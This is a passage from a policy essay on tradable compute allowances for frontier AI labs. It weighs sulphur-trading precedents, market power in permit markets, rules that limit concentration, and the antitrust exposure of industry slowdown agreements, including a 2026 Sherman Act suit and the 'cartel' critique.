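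They also compared the health damage from actual emissions with the damage if each plant had emitted only what its own allowances covered, including any saved ones it used that year. Damage was more than $2 billion higher with trading, roughly ten times the cost saving. Plants west of the Mississippi had sold allowances to plants in the east, where more people breathed the pollution.

The programme may still have done more good than harm, because the comparison holds total emissions roughly constant and so leaves out the benefit of the cap itself, which other researchers put at tens of billions of dollars a year. Congress might not have passed the cap without trading. The result also depends on models of how pollution spreads and on the value given to each early death. Still, the comparison found that trading made it cheaper to reach roughly the same total emissions but led to a worse outcome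 overall.

Eastern plants polluted where more people lived, but not deliberately. Allowances had one national price, so nobody had a financial reason to consider location. Buying compute credits could be more closely linked to harm, because the research skill that makes a lab willing to pay for credits also makes its research more likely to advance the frontier.

### One large trader among five

The analysis so far assumes that labs take the market price as given, but a large lab could influence it. In *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, Hahn (1984) models a market in which one firm is big enough to move the price and the rest are not. Total costs are lowest only if the large firm starts with exactly as many permits as it would use in a competitive market. If it starts with more, it holds back sales to keep the price up, and if it starts with fewer, it holds back purchases to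 keep the price down. The independence property therefore fails, because the regulator's first allocation affects how many permits each firm uses.

Take a leader and four smaller labs with 50 allowances between them. The leader starts with A and uses q. Suppose the last unit of research is worth 10 − 0.2q, in millions of dollars, to the leader. For the other four together it is worth 10 − 0.2 × (50 − q), which is also the price of an allowance. The leader earns most when:

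q = (10 + 0.2 × A + G) / 0.6

G is what the leader gains in its other business when its rivals lose a unit of research, for example by keeping customers who would have switched to a rival's better model. Hahn's model leaves out this gain, and *Exclusionary Manipulation of Markets for Pollution Rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989) adds it.

| Leader starts with | Gain per unit rivals lose | Leader uses | Each other lab uses | Price |
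|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | None | 25 | 6.25 | $5 million |
| 10 | None | 20 | 7.5 | $4 million |
| 40 | None | 30 | 5 | $6 million |
| 40 | $6 million | 40 | 2.5 | $8 million |
| 40 | $9 million | 45 | 1.25 | $9 million |

In the top row, the leader already has what it would use in a competitive market, so it doesn't trade. When it starts with 40 allowances, it does better by selling 10 at $6 million each than 15 at $5 million each. That leaves it with 30 allowances and the others with 5 each.

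If the leading lab gains $6 million from each allowance its rivals lose, it refuses to sell any. If the gain is $9 million, it buys five more allowances at $9 million each to keep them from the other labs, even though the research each one permits is worth less than $2 million to it.

Market power can also limit concentration. A leader that starts with 10 allowances, like everyone else, buys only 10 more, instead of the 15 it would buy in a competitive market, because each purchase raises the price. A regulator that expects one lab to dominate therefore has another reason not to base allocations on past use, which would put that lab in the position of the seller with 40.

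### What a purchase reveals

A lab that buys a large number of credits is probably planning a large training run. With only a few traders, the others could guess who was buying and start their own runs sooner. If a lab suddenly offers a much higher price, that might even suggest it has found a better method. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the danger of an AI disaster increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to skip precautions.

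VCADs would already publish some of this, but they cover past use, while a purchase reveals a lab's plans. The regulator could reduce the problem by running the market itself. It would collect sealed bids, publish a single price, and keep each lab's purchases private until the lab had used them. The regulator would still see every bid, and an unexplained jump in a lab's bids would give auditors a useful early warning.

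### Limits on holding and limits on use

To restrict hoarding, California's carbon market caps each company's holdings at 2.5 million allowances plus 2.5% of the year's supply above 25 million. With a supply of 300 million, the cap is 9.4 million, or about 3% of the total. Allowances that a company needs for its own emissions are exempt.

Such a rule would stop a lab from buying allowances just to leave them unused. It wouldn't stop one lab from doing most of the research, because the exemption would cover every allowance the lab intended to use. Limiting concentration requires a cap on how much a lab can use, regardless of how many allowances it holds. Similarly, under American sulphur rules, a power plant with plenty of allowances still had to meet local air-quality limits.

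The table shows how several rules would affect the same five labs if each started with 10 allowances and none manipulated the price. The gains are the increase in the total value of research compared with no trading.

| Rule | Leader uses | Each other lab uses | Gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trading | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ceiling of 15 units per lab | 15 | 8.75 | $25 million |
| Labs can't sell 80% of their allowances | 18 | 8 | $35 million |
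| Free trading | 25 | 6.25 | $45 million |

The ceiling keeps more than half of the gains while letting the largest project grow by only half, because the most valuable trades happen first, when the leader values another unit at $8 million and the others value one at $2 million. Once the leader has 24 units, another trade is worth little to anyone.

A non-transferable share also protects the smaller labs, since none can sell or lose more than a fifth of its allowances. This is attractive to a government that wants competition, but it keeps all five labs in the race. The leader can still reach 18 units in this example. A new lab with no allowances could buy at most 10, and only if all five labs sold it everything they were allowed to, so the regulator might have to reserve some allowances for newcomers.

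Exchange ratios discourage concentration without banning it. If the leader had to hand in 1.5 allowances for each unit above 10, it would stop at about 17.7 units and total research would fall to about 46.2. The ratio could increase with the lab's size, or with weaker safeguards, as Christoph's multiplier does. In *Efficient Pollution Regulation* (2009), Muller and Mendelsohn used models of how sulphur pollution spreads to estimate the damage from each plant, and proposed basing trading ratios on those estimates. Nobody has a comparable model of how much more dangerous a lab's thirtieth unit of research is than its tenth, so any ratio for compute would be partly a guess.

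The government also has to write the ratios, or at least the power to change them, into the law at the start. In 2005 the EPA decided that power plants in much of the eastern US would have to surrender two sulphur allowances for each ton they emitted from 2010. A federal court ruled in 2008 that the agency had no authority to devalue allowances Congress created. Later rules relied on new, separate allowances, and the original ones were almost worthless by 2012.

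Regular auctions are the best remedy when a holder refuses to sell. The sulphur programme held back 2.8% of allowances for an annual auction, partly so that newcomers could always buy some. California makes some electric utilities put their free allowances up for auction, then returns the proceeds to them for their customers' benefit. Under this rule, a leader couldn't keep its 40 allowances out of the market, but it could still outbid everyone for them. California therefore limits most companies with emissions to cover to 25% of the allowances in each auction. Five labs could still buy everything under such a limit, but with only three, a quarter of the allowances would go unsold.

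A compute regulator should probably start with a ceiling on use and an auction. With a ceiling, the regulator doesn't have to estimate how harm changes with size or prove why a lab is holding on to credits. But it would have to treat labs under common control as one and count joint research projects toward the ceiling. Otherwise, two labs could each stay under the ceiling and train one model together.

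### A market the labs agree among themselves

If American labs set up a credit market without waiting for a law, they would be at serious risk under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

Courts assess agreements under antitrust law in two ways. Some kinds, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, so a court won't consider whether they did any good. Others fall under the rule of reason, under which the court weighs their benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could classify an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output. If the agreement had no purpose beyond restricting output, a safety justification probably wouldn't save it. The firm lists limits on training compute among the forms of coordination that raise antitrust questions.

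Trading makes a cap more flexible, but a court would compare the scheme with having no agreement at all. The labs would still have jointly fixed how much research the industry could do. In each sale, one lab would also pay a competitor to do less research. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that a drug maker's payment to keep a cheaper rival off the market could violate antitrust law, though it applied the rule of reason.

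A safety motive may not help labs much under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling arguably bars agencies from weighing a benefit such as AI safety against harm to competition. If so, the labs would have to show a benefit to competition, perhaps lower prices from moving chips to customers or better products from shared testing.

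Regulators have also taken action against agreements to slow innovation. In 1969 American car makers settled a government suit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal standard. Those agreements held back technology that would have reduced harm, whereas a compute cap would hold back technology that may increase it. The labs would emphasize that difference, but it is again an argument about safety.

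If the labs ran the register themselves, their shared database of research plans and credit bids could also lead to accusations of price fixing. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a suit claiming that Atlantic City casinos fixed room rates through shared software that used their private data, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas in 2025. The risk is a further reason to put an auditor between the labs.

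### Four subscribers sue

A lawsuit is already testing part of this. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to pace AI development and wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for a waiver. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

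On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and contains no internal documents. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, but they don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

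An antitrust case against labs that publicly support a slowdown would be weakest on whether that support amounts to an agreement. Each lab may lawfully slow down on its own, and labs may jointly lobby for a law. A credit market would make the agreement clear, because it would need written rules, a shared cap on compute and signed contracts for each sale.

### Partial safe harbours

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives research joint ventures some protection from antitrust liability. Courts judge them under the rule of reason, and members that notify the government are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. But the act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture, unless the restriction protects confidential information. It could therefore cover a joint safety laboratory, but almost certainly not a cap on each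 lab's own R&D.

The Defense Production Act gives companies a legal defence when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and approved. The Act exists mainly to prepare for emergencies and expand supply, so an agreement to do less research fits it poorly.

Companies can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests a 2014 government statement on sharing cybersecurity information as a model for further guidance. That statement covered technical warnings about attacks, which are much more like reports of dangerous model behaviour than like limits on research. Guidance binds only the agencies that issue it, so subscribers could still sue, though courts may find the guidance persuasive.

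Officials have been sceptical of going further. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who leads the Department of Justice's antitrust work, offered to meet labs about specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, who led it earlier, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law already allows it. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, likewise sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

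The labs have asked for more than a letter. They approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Senators had already tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, as *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports. In November, most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption but said they would welcome guidance. Guidance might settle how labs can share test results, but it would be a fragile basis for a market in which companies traded credits worth millions of dollars.

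### When a government sets the total

If Congress set the cap and a federal agency issued the allowances, labs that complied would be obeying a law instead of an agreement with their competitors. A state could also run a scheme, but private companies that restricted competition under it would be protected from antitrust liability only if the state had clearly adopted the policy and actively supervised it. A California law that let the labs set the cap themselves would probably fail that test.

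Government control of the market wouldn't exempt companies from antitrust law. The 1990 sulphur law expressly kept antitrust law in force for allowance sales. Labs that rigged auction bids or colluded to withhold credits could still face prosecution.

Antitrust law is much weaker against one lab acting alone. Companies generally have no duty to sell to rivals. In a 2007 case, a company was accused of overpaying for logs to ruin a competing sawmill. The Supreme Court required proof that the overbidding had led the company to sell its own products below cost, and that it was likely to recover its losses later. A lab that couldn't get enough credits would struggle to prove either point before it ran out of money. California's new ban on monopolisation gives enforcers another option from 2027, but limits written into the scheme would work faster.

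It is unclear whether Congress will create such a scheme. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that both parties are interested in rules for frontier models, but that divided government will probably make the scope and timing uncertain. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say states may move faster.

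Most proposals under discussion don't involve tradable credits. Amodei's November proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI. Neither rule would let one lab buy another's share of research, so neither would cause the concentration that tradable credits could.

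### The cartel charge

Critics see pacing as a way for the leading companies to protect themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues more fully that AI companies lose money because they must keep spending on better models. If they all slow down together, it says, each can cut that spending without being overtaken, while new rules burden smaller competitors and developers of open models.

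The magazine compares this with American railways, which lobbied for published rates because secret discounts had undermined their cartels and publication made cheating easy to spot. The comparison fits compute credits well, since verified reports of each lab's R&D would let a cartel, as well as a regulator, see who had broken the cap.

There are good replies to parts of the cartel objection. A cartel usually sells less and charges more, but a cap on R&D compute would free chips to serve customers. That should lower prices in the short run, though customers would wait longer for better models. Small developers might also be exempt. Anthropic's proposed framework covers only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

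That exemption doesn't fully address the critics' concern, because a startup that grew past the threshold would suddenly need allowances, and its rivals might hold all of them. Giving allowances away for free would make the problem worse. The 50 allowances in the earlier example, worth $250 million at $5 million each, would go to the companies that had asked for the cap. An annual auction would ease both problems.

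The American Conservative also objects that some evaluators have ties to Anthropic. It says Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A regulator could instead choose the evaluators and pay them from auction income. The labs would still save money on research and lobby over the size of the total, so the cartel charge would be partly valid even for a well-designed scheme. It would be much stronger if the labs set the total themselves and shared out the allowances for free.
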